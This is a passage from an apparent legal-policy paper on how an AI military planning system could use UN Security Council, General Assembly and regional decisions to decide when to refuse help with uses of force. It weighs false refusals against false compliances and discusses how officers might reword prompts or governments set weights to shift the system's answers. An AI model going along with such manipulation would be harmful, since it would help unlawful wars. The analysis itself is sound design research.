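The threshold depends only on the ratio of D to L. If a false refusal is four times as bad as a false compliance, so that D = 4 and L = 1, the system should refuse when p is above 0.8. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should refuse when p is above 0.5. If a false compliance is four times as bad as a false refusal, so that D = 1 and L = 4, the threshold falls to 0.2.

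The authority affects the decision through p. Three hypothetical authorities have different views on striking first. One holds that a state must wait until the attack has begun, one has left the question open, and one allows a strike at the last chance to prevent the attack. The invented probabilities below show what could happen to the officer's request.

| The authority's view of striking first | p | D = 4, L = 1 (refuse above 0.8) | D = L (refuse above 0.5) |
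|---|---|---|---|
| Only after the attack has begun | 0.9 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Question left open | 0.65 | Help | Refuse |
| Allowed at the last chance | 0.2 | Help | Help |

The facts are the same in every row, so a government that could choose its authority after seeing the intelligence could usually get the answer it wanted. It therefore has to choose in advance. When the authority has left the question open, the decision depends on which option would do more harm.

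This calculation matters little when the system uses an authority as permission or prohibition. A system that requires permission treats p as 1 and refuses unless the authority has authorized the act. A system that looks only for prohibitions treats p as 0 and helps until the authority condemns the act. The first refuses however much harm a false refusal would do, and the second helps however much harm a false compliance would do.

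People will disagree about D and L. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, give an example from the law on how wars are fought, in which an autonomous weapon wrongly refuses to engage a lawful target and endangers the allies who were relying on it. In a decision to go to war, a false refusal could leave a city exposed to missiles, while a false compliance could help start an illegal war. Both harms are enormous, and it isn't obvious which is greater. They also vary with the operation. Refusing to plan a raid to arrest a foreign president does little harm if the raid can wait a month, whereas a few hours' delay could ruin a defence against an imminent attack.

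Whoever sets the weights on false refusals and false compliances has a great deal of power over the system. If the deploying government declares that a false refusal is 99 times as bad as a false compliance, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the system will help with almost anything that the authority has not clearly ruled out. An outside reading of the law then has very little effect on what the system does. It also has little effect if officers can change p by rewording their requests, and Maas and Olasunkanmi note that slight changes in a prompt can alter a model's answer. So the designers would have to fix the weights before a crisis and test the system on many versions of the same request. They could also send cases near the threshold to human reviewers.

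### Six tests for an authority

The Security Council, the General Assembly, regional organizations, the International Court of Justice and expert restatements of the law can be compared on six points.

1. Independence from the deploying government. Can that government write, block or change what the authority says? A veto gives a government some control even if it cannot dictate the result.
2. Speaking before the act. Does the authority give its view, or at least a usable rule, before the force is used? A condemnation that arrives a month later cannot stop a single night's raid.
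3. Clarity. Would competent readers with different loyalties draw the same conclusion from what the authority has said? If they would not, p stays in the middle and the decision depends on the assumed costs.
4. Coverage. How many of the situations that a planning system will meet does the authority address? Silence leads to false refusals if the system needs permission, and to false compliance if it looks only for prohibitions.
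5. Currency. Does the authority keep up with changes in the law? Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, count the law's capacity to change among the reasons for aligning AI systems with it, but an agent gets that benefit only if its source changes too.
6. Acceptance by states. Do governments, including the deploying one, treat the authority's view as binding or at least as good evidence of the law? Kolt and colleagues base much of the case for aligning AI with law on democratic lawmaking. International law has no world legislature behind it, so its claim to legitimacy rests mainly on the consent of states.

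An authority must be independent, because otherwise the system is back to following the national interpretation. The other five tests are matters of degree, and they often conflict. A court that waits for a full hearing may give a clear and widely accepted answer years after the strike, while a political body that meets overnight may answer in time but choose vague words so that more members will agree. Independence can also reduce acceptance, since powerful states are often least willing to accept bodies they cannot control.

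## Security Council authorization

The Security Council is the obvious authority to try first. Only its vote can make an otherwise unlawful use of force lawful, and every UN member has agreed under Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. It also publishes its authorizations, so a planning system can look them up.

### How the Council authorizes force

Chapter VII of the Charter gives the Council its powers to coerce states. Under Article 39, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. According to Graham, it usually finds a "threat to the peace", even when a war is under way, and it has applied the phrase to civil strife, coups and human rights abuses. A threat to the peace need not involve an armed attack, or even an imminent one, so the Council can authorize force that no state could justify as self-defence.

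Article 42 allows military action where sanctions and other peaceful measures have failed or would be inadequate. The Charter's drafters expected members to make troops available to the Council by special agreement, but no state has ever done so. Instead the Council authorizes states, regional organizations or UN missions to use force. Graham counts about 170 authorizations since 1990, many of them renewals.

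A resolution needs at least nine of fifteen votes and no vote against it from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States). An abstention is not a veto. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) describes a meeting on 30 October at which Russia vetoed an American draft. A Russian draft then got one vote against, eleven abstentions and only three votes in favour, too few to pass even without a US veto.

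The Council avoids the word "force" when authorizing it. Since 1990 its authorizations have usually contained the words "Acting under Chapter VII", followed by a paragraph in which the Council "authorizes" or "decides" on "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". Paragraphs in which it "urges" or "calls upon" states are only recommendations. This wording is customary rather than legally required, but Graham holds that an authorization must be express. A planning system could therefore begin by searching for the formula. The formula would only show that somebody may use force for some purpose, so the system would have to process the rest of the resolution to determine whether its own government's operation qualifies.

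### Reading two authorizations

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the UN Security Council demanded its withdrawal in Resolution 660. On 29 November, the Council authorized force in *Resolution 678* (1990) by twelve votes to two, with China abstaining. It adopted Resolution 1973 on 17 March 2011, as Muammar Qadhafi's army closed in on the rebel-held Libyan city of Benghazi. The United Nations' *Security Council Approves 'No-Fly Zone' over Libya* (2011) contains the full text and records ten votes in favour, none against and five abstentions.

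| | Resolution 678 (Iraq) | Resolution 1973 (Libya) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | States cooperating with the government of Kuwait | States that have notified the UN Secretary-General, alone or through regional organizations |
| For what purpose | To uphold resolution 660 and "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and to restore peace and security in the area | To protect civilians and civilian areas under threat of attack, and to enforce a ban on flights |
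| Within what limits | None stated | No foreign occupation force on any part of Libyan territory; humanitarian flights exempt from the ban |
| From when | After 15 January 1991, unless Iraq has complied | At once |
| Until when | No end date | No end date, but the Council will keep it under review |

Some of these conditions are easy to check, such as whether a government has notified the Secretary-General. Others need interpretation. For example, a ban on a "foreign occupation force" does not obviously exclude every foreign soldier, and Britain, France and Italy sent military advisers to the Libyan rebels in April 2011.

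The Council authorized force in Libya for a far narrower purpose than in Iraq. Graham treats resolution 678, the Iraqi authorization, as an exception because the Council seldom authorizes force for anything as general as restoring peace and security. Neither authorization had an end date, which is also a problem. The Council expressly ended the Libyan authorization on 31 October 2011, eleven days after Qadhafi's death, but it had not expressly ended the Iraqi one by 2003, when the United States and Britain relied on it to start another war.

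### Iraq in 2003 and the revived authorization

An American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in February 1991. That April the Council set the terms of a formal cease-fire in resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, refrain from developing nuclear weapons, and admit inspectors. In November 2002 the Council unanimously decided in resolution 1441 that Iraq was in "material breach" of its obligations. It gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply", warned of "serious consequences", and decided to meet again if inspectors reported further failures. The United States, Britain and Spain sought another resolution but withdrew their draft on 17 March 2003 when they could not get the votes. The invasion began three days later.

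The British Attorney General and the American government argued that they already had an authorization:

1. Resolution 678 allowed force to uphold the Council's resolutions on Iraq and restore peace in the area, and it had no end date.
2. Resolution 687 suspended that permission without cancelling it, on condition that Iraq disarm.
3. Resolution 1441 established that Iraq had broken the condition.
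4. So the suspension was over, and states could again use force under resolution 678.

This had some precedent. In January 1993 American, British and French aircraft bombed Iraqi targets after the Council accused Iraq of a material breach, and Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali said the raid had a mandate under resolution 678.

Critics disputed each premise. The preamble to resolution 678 refers to the "above-mentioned" resolutions that followed resolution 660, all of which date from 1990 and concern the invasion of Kuwait. If "all subsequent relevant resolutions" means the same group, states could not use resolution 678 to enforce disarmament terms that the Council had yet to write. Supporters replied that the authorizing paragraph uses "above-mentioned" only for the resolutions that Iraq had to implement by the deadline, not for those that states could uphold by force, and that it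 separately authorizes force to restore peace in the whole area. On the second premise, critics pointed out that the cease-fire took effect once Iraq formally accepted its terms, and that the Council had reserved any "further steps" for itself.

The dispute over resolution 1441 was about the purpose of the meeting it promised. Critics said that the Council had given Iraq a final chance and arranged to discuss the result, but had not yet authorized an invasion. On the day of the vote, the American and British ambassadors had assured the other members that the text contained no "automaticity". Supporters of the invasion answered that the Council had promised only to "consider" the situation, not to vote on it, and that the American ambassador had kept open the option of enforcing earlier resolutions.

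Graham does not settle the matter. The manual's experts could not agree on who may resume fighting when a state breaks a permanent cease-fire that the Council has established. Some thought the victim may treat the cease-fire as over if the Council finds a material breach, while others would let the aggrieved party decide for itself. Neither view clearly supports the invaders. The Council had found a material breach, but the victim in 1990 was Kuwait, and Iraq was not attacking Kuwait in 2003.

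The critics had the better argument, mainly because an authorization has to be express and the Council had deliberately avoided giving one in 2002. Most international lawyers agreed with them. But a planning system that searched for permission would still have found a real authorization, in the usual wording, that the Council had never repealed. If the system had been told to accept any defensible reading, it would have helped with the invasion.

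Designers could reduce this risk with a rule that an authorization lapses once the Council has established a formal cease-fire, unless the Council expressly allows states to resume fighting. Under that rule, the system would have refused to help with the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, but also with the raid of January 1993, which the Secretary-General considered lawful.

### Libya in 2011 and the limits of a mandate

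The Council worded the Libyan authorization much more tightly, but states still disagreed over it. On the night of the vote, the Russian ambassador complained that nobody had explained who would enforce the measures or what the limits of the engagement would be. China said its questions had also gone unanswered. Russia and China both abstained. NATO took command of the operation at the end of March.

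The early air strikes on tanks outside Benghazi fit the purpose of protecting civilians, but by summer NATO was bombing command posts in Tripoli and weakening the forces blocking the rebels. In April, President Obama and the leaders of Britain and France had written that their mandate was not to remove Qadhafi by force, but that operations had to continue while he remained in power.

NATO's defenders argued that Qadhafi's army was the main threat to civilians, so breaking its command protected them. Critics answered that the Council had authorized force to protect civilians, not to help the rebels win. In the autumn, the rebels besieged the loyalist town of Sirte with NATO's help, and the threat to civilians there came largely from the rebels.

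The United Nations' record of statements from the night of the vote would not have helped a planning system much. Germany, which abstained, understood the Council to be telling Qadhafi to give up power immediately. The United States, which voted in favour, said the purpose was to protect civilians and that Libyans should decide their country's future.

A system that checked one target at a time would probably have missed the shift from protecting civilians to overthrowing the government. On 20 October NATO aircraft struck a convoy leaving Sirte. NATO said the vehicles were armed and threatened civilians, and that it had not known Qadhafi was among the passengers. Rebels caught and killed him soon afterwards. A planning system told only that armed vehicles were endangering civilians would have judged the strike to be within the mandate.

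The AI system would do better to check from time to time whether the campaign would stop if civilians were no longer in danger. In April 2011 the African Union proposed a cease-fire, which Qadhafi accepted in principle and the rebels rejected because it left him in power. If a government would keep bombing after a cease-fire that reliably protected civilians, it is no longer acting for the purpose the Council authorized. The protection would have to be reliable because Qadhafi had announced cease-fires before and kept attacking.

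Broad readings also make later authorizations harder to obtain. Russia and China cited Libya when they opposed Council action on Syria. Russia has since vetoed eighteen drafts on that war, ten of them together with China, according to *Living with the Veto* (2026), a study by the independent research group Security Council Report. AI systems that visibly kept to the narrower reading might make such authorizations easier to obtain, because other governments could place more trust in a promise to stay within it. Maas and Olasunkanmi give this reason in proposing treaty-following agents.

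### When there is no resolution

Most uses of force have no Security Council authorization, so designers must decide what the system does in those cases. Under a strict rule, it would refuse to help with any of them. That would contradict Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense, and would also block operations to which the local government has consented.

A strict rule requiring Security Council authorization would have kept a planning system from helping Kuwait for five and a half months, from the invasion in August 1990 until the Council's deadline in January 1991. Ukraine would have been worse off under the same rule, because Russia could have blocked authorization indefinitely. On 25 February 2022, the day after its full-scale invasion began, Russia vetoed a resolution deploring the invasion.

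A mixed rule, which accepts either an authorization or self-defence, fits the Charter much better if it also allows for consent. But governments without an authorization nearly always claim self-defence, and each judges its own claim first. Unless the designers choose a second authority to interpret Article 51, the system will still rely on its own government's lawyers.

The Security Council can review a claim of self-defence and even decide, with binding effect, that the state making the claim is the aggressor, but it usually calls for a cease-fire without assigning blame. The exceptions Graham lists all concern Israel. They include resolution 487 of 1981, in which the Council condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor. That resolution is useful evidence against the legality of striking a threat that is not yet imminent, but an AI system can't learn the law of self-defence from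 a few decisions about one country.

### Reporting, and when self-defence ends

Article 51 gives the Council two roles in self-defence. States must report to it the measures they take, and their right to self-defence lasts only "until the Security Council has taken the measures necessary" to maintain peace.

A state's report to the Council can be short. It has to explain that the state believes it is responding to an armed attack, but it need not disclose intelligence or show that the force was necessary and proportionate. In June 2025, for example, the United States wrote to the Council that it had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in collective self-defence of Israel. According to Graham, failing to report weakens a state's credibility but does not make its self-defence unlawful.

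Before helping, a planning system could require a draft of the self-defence report that Article 51 obliges states to send to the Security Council. The draft would name the attack, the attacker and the state being defended. Government lawyers would still write it, so it would not be an independent view of the law. But they would have to give a justification that other governments will read, which is harder than persuading an officer in a classified memo. In a real emergency a few sentences would be enough, so the requirement should rarely make the system refuse legitimate requests.

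The "until" clause is harder to apply. On Graham's account, a binding cease-fire order suspends the right of self-defence, but a recommendation does not. Sanctions and other measures end the right only if they stop the attack. Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed sanctions and affirmed the right of self-defence in the same resolution. A defender may resume fighting if the attacker breaks a temporary cease-fire while its attack persists.

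A system could apply these rules if the Council made clear which kind of decision it was taking, but the Council rarely does. It "calls upon" the parties to stop more often than it "demands" that they stop, and it doesn't always mention Chapter VII. A permanent member can also use its veto to keep the clause from taking effect. On 4 June and 18 September 2025, the United States vetoed drafts demanding a cease-fire in Gaza (Dag Hammarskjöld Library, *Security Council*, the UN's list of vetoes).

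### Whom the Council can restrain

The five permanent members include the leading military AI powers, the United States and China. Each can veto a resolution that condemns its operations or orders it to stop. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but members have almost entirely ignored this rule since 1960. Several governments want to revive the rule, though Security Council Report notes that it has never covered decisions under Chapter VII. Abolishing the veto would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

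By 7 April 2026 the permanent members had cast 320 vetoes, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia, including the Soviet Union, cast 156, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18. Britain and France have cast none since 1990. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed a panel to monitor sanctions on Iran, although eleven members had voted for it, as reported in Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia vetoed a resolution on Western Sahara in October.

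Permanent members use the veto to protect their friends as well as themselves. Since its first veto in 1970, the United States has used the veto more than any other member, most often to block decisions it considered harmful to Israel. Israel is not a permanent member, but this protection means it has less to fear from the Council than its position in the Charter suggests. The Council is a much more independent authority for a state without such a protector.

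Events in 2025 and 2026 show that the Council does little to restrain the strongest states. In February 2025 Russia vetoed two amendments to a resolution on Ukraine, one of which would have reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. After the raid on Caracas in January 2026 the Council held an emergency meeting but adopted no resolution against it. American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war the following month, and vetoes have blocked efforts to end it, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

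The United States had cast 94 vetoes by the end of 2025, and the total was still 94 on 7 April 2026. It therefore did not need its veto in the three months after the raid on Caracas, because any draft it wanted to stop either lacked the nine votes to pass or was never put to a vote. An AI system that refused only what the Council had condemned would have helped with that raid and with the strikes on Iran.

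The Council still authorizes force when no permanent member is willing to veto it. It approved a force to suppress gangs in Haiti in September 2025 and a stabilization force for Gaza that November, with Russia and China abstaining both times. If the Council is deadlocked, it can refer the matter to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure, but the Assembly can only make recommendations.

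The veto is much less of a problem if the system treats the Council's decisions as permission. The United States can block any resolution it dislikes, but it cannot pass one alone, as it found in March 2003. A system that required an authorization for operations with no other legal basis would therefore impose a check that Washington could not remove. But this would also give Russia and China a veto over those operations, whatever their merits. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without an authorization because it expected Russia to refuse one.

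### What makes a resolution hard to fake

An authorization is also easier to verify than a legal opinion that a government writes for itself. Unlike the Office of Legal Counsel's classified opinion on the boat strikes, a Council resolution is public, with a number, a date and a record of who voted for it. An officer can attach a weak legal opinion to a request, but the system can detect an invented resolution by checking its own copy of the UN's records, which someone outside the officer's command would have to maintain.

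An authorization is also a binding decision, whereas most Council resolutions only make recommendations. Under Article 103 of the Charter, members' Charter obligations prevail over those under other treaties, so a state can't escape a binding decision by citing an agreement with an ally. No court has struck down a Council authorization. An AI system that finds a clear authorization can therefore rely on it with more confidence than on almost any other text in this field.

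There are few enough authorizations, about 170 since 1990, that a team of lawyers could read them all in advance and record who each one allows to act, for what purpose, within what limits and until when. They could also mark disputed points, such as the meaning of "all subsequent relevant resolutions", before any government's operation depended on the answer. If an officer later claimed that the UN had approved a mission, the system could compare it with the lawyers' entry and refuse if the mission fell outside the mandate and had no other legal basis.

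## Votes of the UN General Assembly

A permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution against itself, but no state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote. The Assembly is therefore the natural place to turn when the Council is blocked. *General Assembly Responses to Conflict and Crisis Situations* (Gaston, Nickel and Hinkhouse, 2026) covers 46 conflicts and crises on which the Assembly has passed resolutions since 1950. In 34 of them, the Assembly acted after an actual or presumed veto in the Council.

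The Assembly's lack of a veto matters most for AI systems run by the permanent members of the Security Council. The United States can lobby other governments before an Assembly vote, but it lost the votes on its invasions of Grenada and Panama by wide margins.

### What the Assembly can and cannot do

The procedure for moving a crisis from the Council to the Assembly dates from the Korean War. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, the Council could recommend military help for the South only because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. The Soviet delegates soon returned and began using their veto, so US Secretary of State Dean Acheson proposed taking the matter to the Assembly.

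The UN General Assembly's *Uniting for peace* (1950), or resolution 377, applies when a veto stops the Security Council from dealing with a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Assembly then considers the matter at once and may recommend collective measures. These can include armed force if someone has already broken the peace or committed aggression, but not if there is only a threat. If the Assembly is not in session, it can hold an emergency special session within 24 hours of a request from either a majority of UN members or nine members of the Council (originally seven). The veto does not apply to that request. In January 1980 the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution on its intervention in Afghanistan, and the Council then sent the matter to the Assembly by twelve votes to two, according to the United Nations University's *6th Emergency Special Session*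 (2024).

The Uniting for Peace procedure matters less than its reputation suggests. Just Security's *From Peacekeepers to Naval Convoys* (2025) counts only eleven uses and notes that the procedure gives the Assembly no powers beyond those in the Charter. The Assembly now meets almost all year and can take up a conflict in a regular session, as it did with Grenada.

The International Court of Justice set out the limits of the Assembly's powers in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), an advisory opinion. Several states, including France and the Soviet Union, had refused to pay for UN peacekeepers in the Middle East or the Congo. The judges decided by nine votes to five that members had to share these costs. They held that the Security Council's responsibility for peace is "primary", not exclusive. The Assembly may make recommendations about particular conflicts, and may even organize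 a peacekeeping force if the states concerned consent, but only the Council can order coercive action against a state.

An Assembly vote therefore cannot give an AI system permission in the way that a Council authorization can. Johnson (2014), in *Uniting for Peace*, argues that the Assembly can safely recommend force only where the force would be lawful self-defence anyway. If a veto had blocked the authorization to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, for example, the Assembly could have urged states to help Kuwait defend itself. But the Assembly could not make an invasion to stop a genocide lawful, because its recommendations do not release states from Article 2(4). An independent commission suggested in 2001 that an overwhelming Assembly majority would give such an intervention "a high degree of legitimacy". That may be true politically, but a system that treated the vote as permission would be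 helping with force that the Charter still forbids.

A condemnation needn't be binding, because the ban on force already binds every member. The vote is evidence of how other governments think the ban applies. When 141 states deplore an invasion as aggression, an AI system run by one of the victim's allies also has good evidence that an armed attack has taken place, which collective self-defence requires.

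### The Definition of Aggression

In 1974 the Assembly also adopted a general definition of aggression, a term the Charter does not define. Many non-aligned states hoped during the Cold War that a definition would help protect them from outside interference. Resolution 3314, adopted without a vote, defines aggression as a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the Charter. Its examples include invasion, bombardment, a blockade of ports, an attack on another state's forces, and sending armed bands to carry out comparably grave attacks.

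A planning system can apply this definition before anyone uses force. The definition's most useful provision is a presumption that the state which uses force first, in breach of the Charter, has committed aggression. In the example of the half-fuelled missile battery, the officer wants to bombard a neighbour that has not yet attacked, so the system would presume the strike is unlawful and ask for a reason to think otherwise.

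The officer's reason would be self-defence. The definition leaves the Charter's rules on lawful force unchanged, so it can't be used to settle whether Germany or Australia is right about striking first. In the earlier formula, the definition gives p a high starting value but doesn't specify how far a claim of imminent attack should lower p.

The Assembly seldom uses the word "aggression". It did so in November 1981, over Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor five months earlier, and again in 2022 over Ukraine. Gaston and colleagues found that it usually refers instead to sovereignty, territorial integrity or the ban on force. A system that searched for the word "aggression" would miss the resolutions on Grenada and Panama, in which the Assembly deplored violations of international law.

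### Would "manifest" work as a refusal standard?

In 2010 the member states of the International Criminal Court agreed in Kampala on amendments defining the crime of aggression. They kept the 1974 list of acts almost unchanged but added conditions that make the crime much narrower. Only a person who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it. The act must also be one that "by its character, gravity and scale, constitutes a manifest violation" of the Charter, and the states agreed that none of those three features is enough by itself. This threshold excludes minor border incidents and operations whose legality is seriously disputed, such as NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia over Kosovo.

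Designers could tell an AI system to refuse only manifest violations. The system would then make very few false refusals, and a government might accept the rule more readily because it would rarely block the government's plans. The system would refuse to help with an invasion like Iraq's of Kuwait, but it would not refuse the strike on the missile battery, since several governments accept some right to act before an attack begins.

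The Kampala test would also let too much else pass. The 2003 invasion of Iraq was enormous in gravity and scale, but its defenders had an argument from real Security Council resolutions, so a system might well conclude that the violation was not manifest. A government planning a very large war can therefore still get the system's help if its lawyers make the law look doubtful enough. Under the earlier formula, the system should refuse at a lower probability of illegality as the harm from an unlawful war grows.

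A criminal court also has a reason for caution that an AI system lacks, because the court can imprison an innocent person. A false refusal does more harm in some operations than in others, but a fixed "manifest" threshold is the same for all of them.

The test would be more useful as a minimum, so that the system would refuse a manifest violation however much weight the deploying government gave to avoiding false refusals. A government that gave this great weight could get help with many doubtful operations, but not with an open war of conquest. The system would have to judge scale from the whole campaign rather than from a single air strike.

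### How many votes should count?

Designers could use Assembly votes as prohibitions, so that the system refuses to help with an operation once the Assembly has passed a resolution declaring it unlawful or demanding that the state carrying it out stop or withdraw. They would then have to decide how large a majority to require.

The table shows six such votes. The UN General Assembly's *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (1980) lists how each country voted in the first. *Grenada (1983)* and *Ukraine (2014, 2022)*, both published by the United Nations University in 2024, describe two others. The percentages leave out abstentions because the Assembly's rules do not count an abstaining state as voting.

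| Vote | Days after force began | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of yes and no votes in favour | Majority of all members? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, January 1980 | About 20 | 104 | 18 | 18 | 85% | Yes (77 needed) |
| Grenada, November 1983 | 8 | 108 | 9 | 27 | 92% | Yes (80 needed) |
| US air strikes on Libya, November 1986 | 219 | 79 | 28 | 33 | 74% | No (80 needed) |
| Panama, December 1989 | 9 | 75 | 20 | 40 | 79% | No (80 needed) |
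| Ukraine, March 2022 | 6 | 141 | 5 | 35 | 97% | Yes (97 needed) |
| Ukraine, February 2025 | 1,096 | 93 | 18 | 65 | 84% | No (97 needed) |

All six resolutions pass both a simple-majority test and a two-thirds test, because the Charter already requires two thirds of those voting for recommendations on international peace and security. Neither test would therefore exclude any such recommendation that the Assembly had validly adopted.

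Requiring a majority of all members is a demanding test. The resolution on Libya fell one vote short, the 2025 resolution on Ukraine four and the resolution on Panama five. A system using this test would have refused to help the Soviet Union in Afghanistan but continued to help the United States in Panama.

The argument for the higher bar is that 75 states out of 159 are a weak basis for telling a government that its war is illegal. But the test counts a state that abstains or stays away as if it had voted no, and a powerful government can fairly easily persuade states to do either. The Grenada resolution would have failed this test if the United States had persuaded 29 of the 108 supporters to abstain. It would have had to persuade 91 for the resolution to fail the two-thirds test. Many small states would find it much easier to miss the meeting than to vote against a resolution defending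 a small state's independence.

The two-thirds rule is therefore the better choice, even though it only repeats the Charter's requirement. Designers who distrust thin majorities could have the system send a case like Panama to human reviewers instead of refusing outright.

Whether a resolution triggers the rule depends on its wording as well as its vote count. In March 2014, after Russia seized Crimea, 100 states backed a resolution that called the referendum there invalid. But the resolution called on "all States" to refrain from force and did not demand a Russian withdrawal, so it would not clearly trigger the rule. In June 2025, 149 states voted to demand that Israel end its blockade of Gaza, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Demanding Israel Immediately End Blockade of Gaza*. That demand would stop a system from helping with the blockade, but it does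 not establish that Israel had no right to use force at all.

### Votes that follow alliances or change with them

Governments do not vote like judges. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN vote on Afghanistan* reported in 1980 that most third-world states still would not judge the East by the criteria they applied to the West. The Assembly's resolution deplored the armed intervention in Afghanistan without naming the Soviet Union. Grenada, then under a left-wing government, voted against it. Nicaragua abstained, and three years later asked the Assembly to take up the American invasion of Grenada. The debates do not much resemble court hearings either. The UN General Assembly's record of the Grenada meeting shows that a delegate moved to close the debate and vote while other states were still waiting to speak.

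Even so, the Assembly condemned the Soviet Union with 104 votes and the United States with 108, less than four years apart. A body that only followed one bloc would not have done both. Votes that go against a state's own alliances are especially good evidence. Iraq, for example, voted for the Afghanistan resolution despite its friendship treaty with Moscow. The designers could also require some support from the accused government's allies, although that would give those allies something close to a veto.

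A harder problem is that the vote count can change while the facts stay the same. In February 2023, 141 states voted for a resolution again demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. Two years later, with Russian troops still in Ukraine and the Charter unchanged, only 93 states supported a resolution repeating the demand. The United States, which had voted for the earlier resolutions, voted against this one, as did Russia.

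The Assembly's yearly resolution against the American embargo on Cuba does not concern armed force, but support for it has fallen even more steeply. *Resolution Against U.S. Embargo on Cuba Faces Waning Support at UN* (Gomez, 2026) reports 187 votes for it in 2024, and Global Issues' *Backing for UN call to end Cuba embargo falls to 20-year low* (2026) reports 165 in 2025 and 130 in October 2026. Support fell while the United States increased its pressure on Cuba by adding a fuel embargo.

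If an AI system always followed the latest vote count, a government could end the system's refusal by winning back a few dozen states. Designers can prevent this by having the system keep refusing, once the Assembly has condemned an operation, until the state withdraws, the Assembly expressly lifts its condemnation by the same two-thirds majority, or the Council authorizes the force. Under that rule the system would still refuse after the drop to 93 votes, even if its designers require a majority of all members, because the resolution of March 2022 still stands. But the refusal should cover only the condemned operation, because a state that has invaded one neighbour keeps its right to defend itself against an unrelated attack by another.

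### Late votes and missing votes

Most of these votes came too late to prevent anything. The quickest in the table took six days, and the vote condemning the American strikes on Libya came seven months after a single night of bombing. The United Nations University dates the end of the intervention in Grenada to the day of the vote. An emergency session within 24 hours would help a little, but delegates would still have to negotiate a text and gather enough votes.

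The Assembly often holds no vote on a use of force. It never voted to condemn the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and it does not appear to have voted on the legality of the 2026 raid on Caracas or of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. In April 2026 it debated a Chinese and Russian veto concerning the Strait of Hormuz. The Express Tribune's *UN General Assembly debates Strait of Hormuz closure* reports that Iran's ambassador used the meeting to call the American naval blockade a "clear act of aggression", but this was a statement by one party to the war, not a finding by the Assembly.

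The missing Assembly votes also leave the UN's record one-sided when the Security Council does act. On 11 March 2026 the Council adopted a resolution, by thirteen votes with two abstentions, that demanded Iran stop attacking the Gulf states but did not mention the American and Israeli strikes (AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026)). A system that looked only for UN condemnations would have restrained Iran but not the United States. The system should therefore never treat the lack of an Assembly vote as approval, but instead consult another authority, such as a court's judgments or an expert restatement.

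As with other prohibitions, the votes matter most in long wars. A Russian planning system tied to the Assembly would have helped with the first six days of the invasion of Ukraine, which is a serious failure. It would have refused to help for the next 1,090 days, up to the vote of February 2025, leaving Russia's staff to plan missile strikes, supply routes and new offensives without it.

If the system stops helping in the middle of a war, it could endanger soldiers who already depend on it. It should keep helping to evacuate the wounded and bring troops home, since the Assembly usually demands withdrawal. It could also help protect a retreating column from attack, but officers would be tempted to describe new offensives as protection. The designers could limit this help to units that are actually leaving, and have the system check their movements against the withdrawal plan.

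## Decisions of regional organizations

Regional organizations can often decide faster than the General Assembly, because they have fewer members to persuade and those members know the area. When soldiers tried to seize power in Benin on 7 December 2025, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) ordered troops into the country the same day. A planning system that relied on ECOWAS to judge whether force was lawful would have had an answer almost at once. But the UN Charter gives regional organizations very little power to make force lawful.

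### What Chapter VIII allows

Chapter VIII of the United Nations Charter covers regional organizations. Article 52 lets states form regional bodies to deal with local threats to peace, and requires members to try to settle local disputes through them before going to the Security Council. Article 53 lets the Council use these bodies for enforcement, which means coercive action against a state, but provides that "no enforcement action shall be taken" by them without the Council's authorization. Article 54 requires them to keep the Council informed of what they do and plan to do.

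On Graham's reading, enforcement does not include collective self-defence or force to which the territorial state has consented. A regional organization that approves an operation may therefore be supplying any of three things:

- **Consent.** Its members may have agreed by treaty that the organization can send troops into their territory in certain situations.
- **Collective defence.** A member that has suffered an armed attack asks for help, and the organization arranges it. A treaty can add conditions to this right but cannot widen it.
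- **Its own authorization.** The organization claims that its vote makes force lawful, although the target has not agreed and nobody has suffered an armed attack. Article 53 rules this out unless the Security Council authorizes the operation.

Governments have often blurred these categories, usually because their case for consent or self-defence was weak.

### Cuba in 1962 and Grenada in 1983

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the US Navy would stop ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles. He called this a "quarantine" because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The next day the Organization of American States (OAS), which had excluded Cuba's government that January, backed the plan. The Maritime Executive's *Defusing the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes the OAS's call for members to take measures "including the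 use of armed force". Brazil, Mexico and Bolivia abstained on a passage about using force against the missiles already in Cuba.

The State Department's lawyers relied mainly on the OAS vote rather than on self-defence, since nobody had attacked the United States. They argued that the quarantine was not "enforcement action", because the term meant measures that OAS members were obliged to take, and the OAS had only recommended this one. They also argued that the Security Council had in effect approved, because it had discussed the quarantine and never voted on a Soviet draft condemning it.

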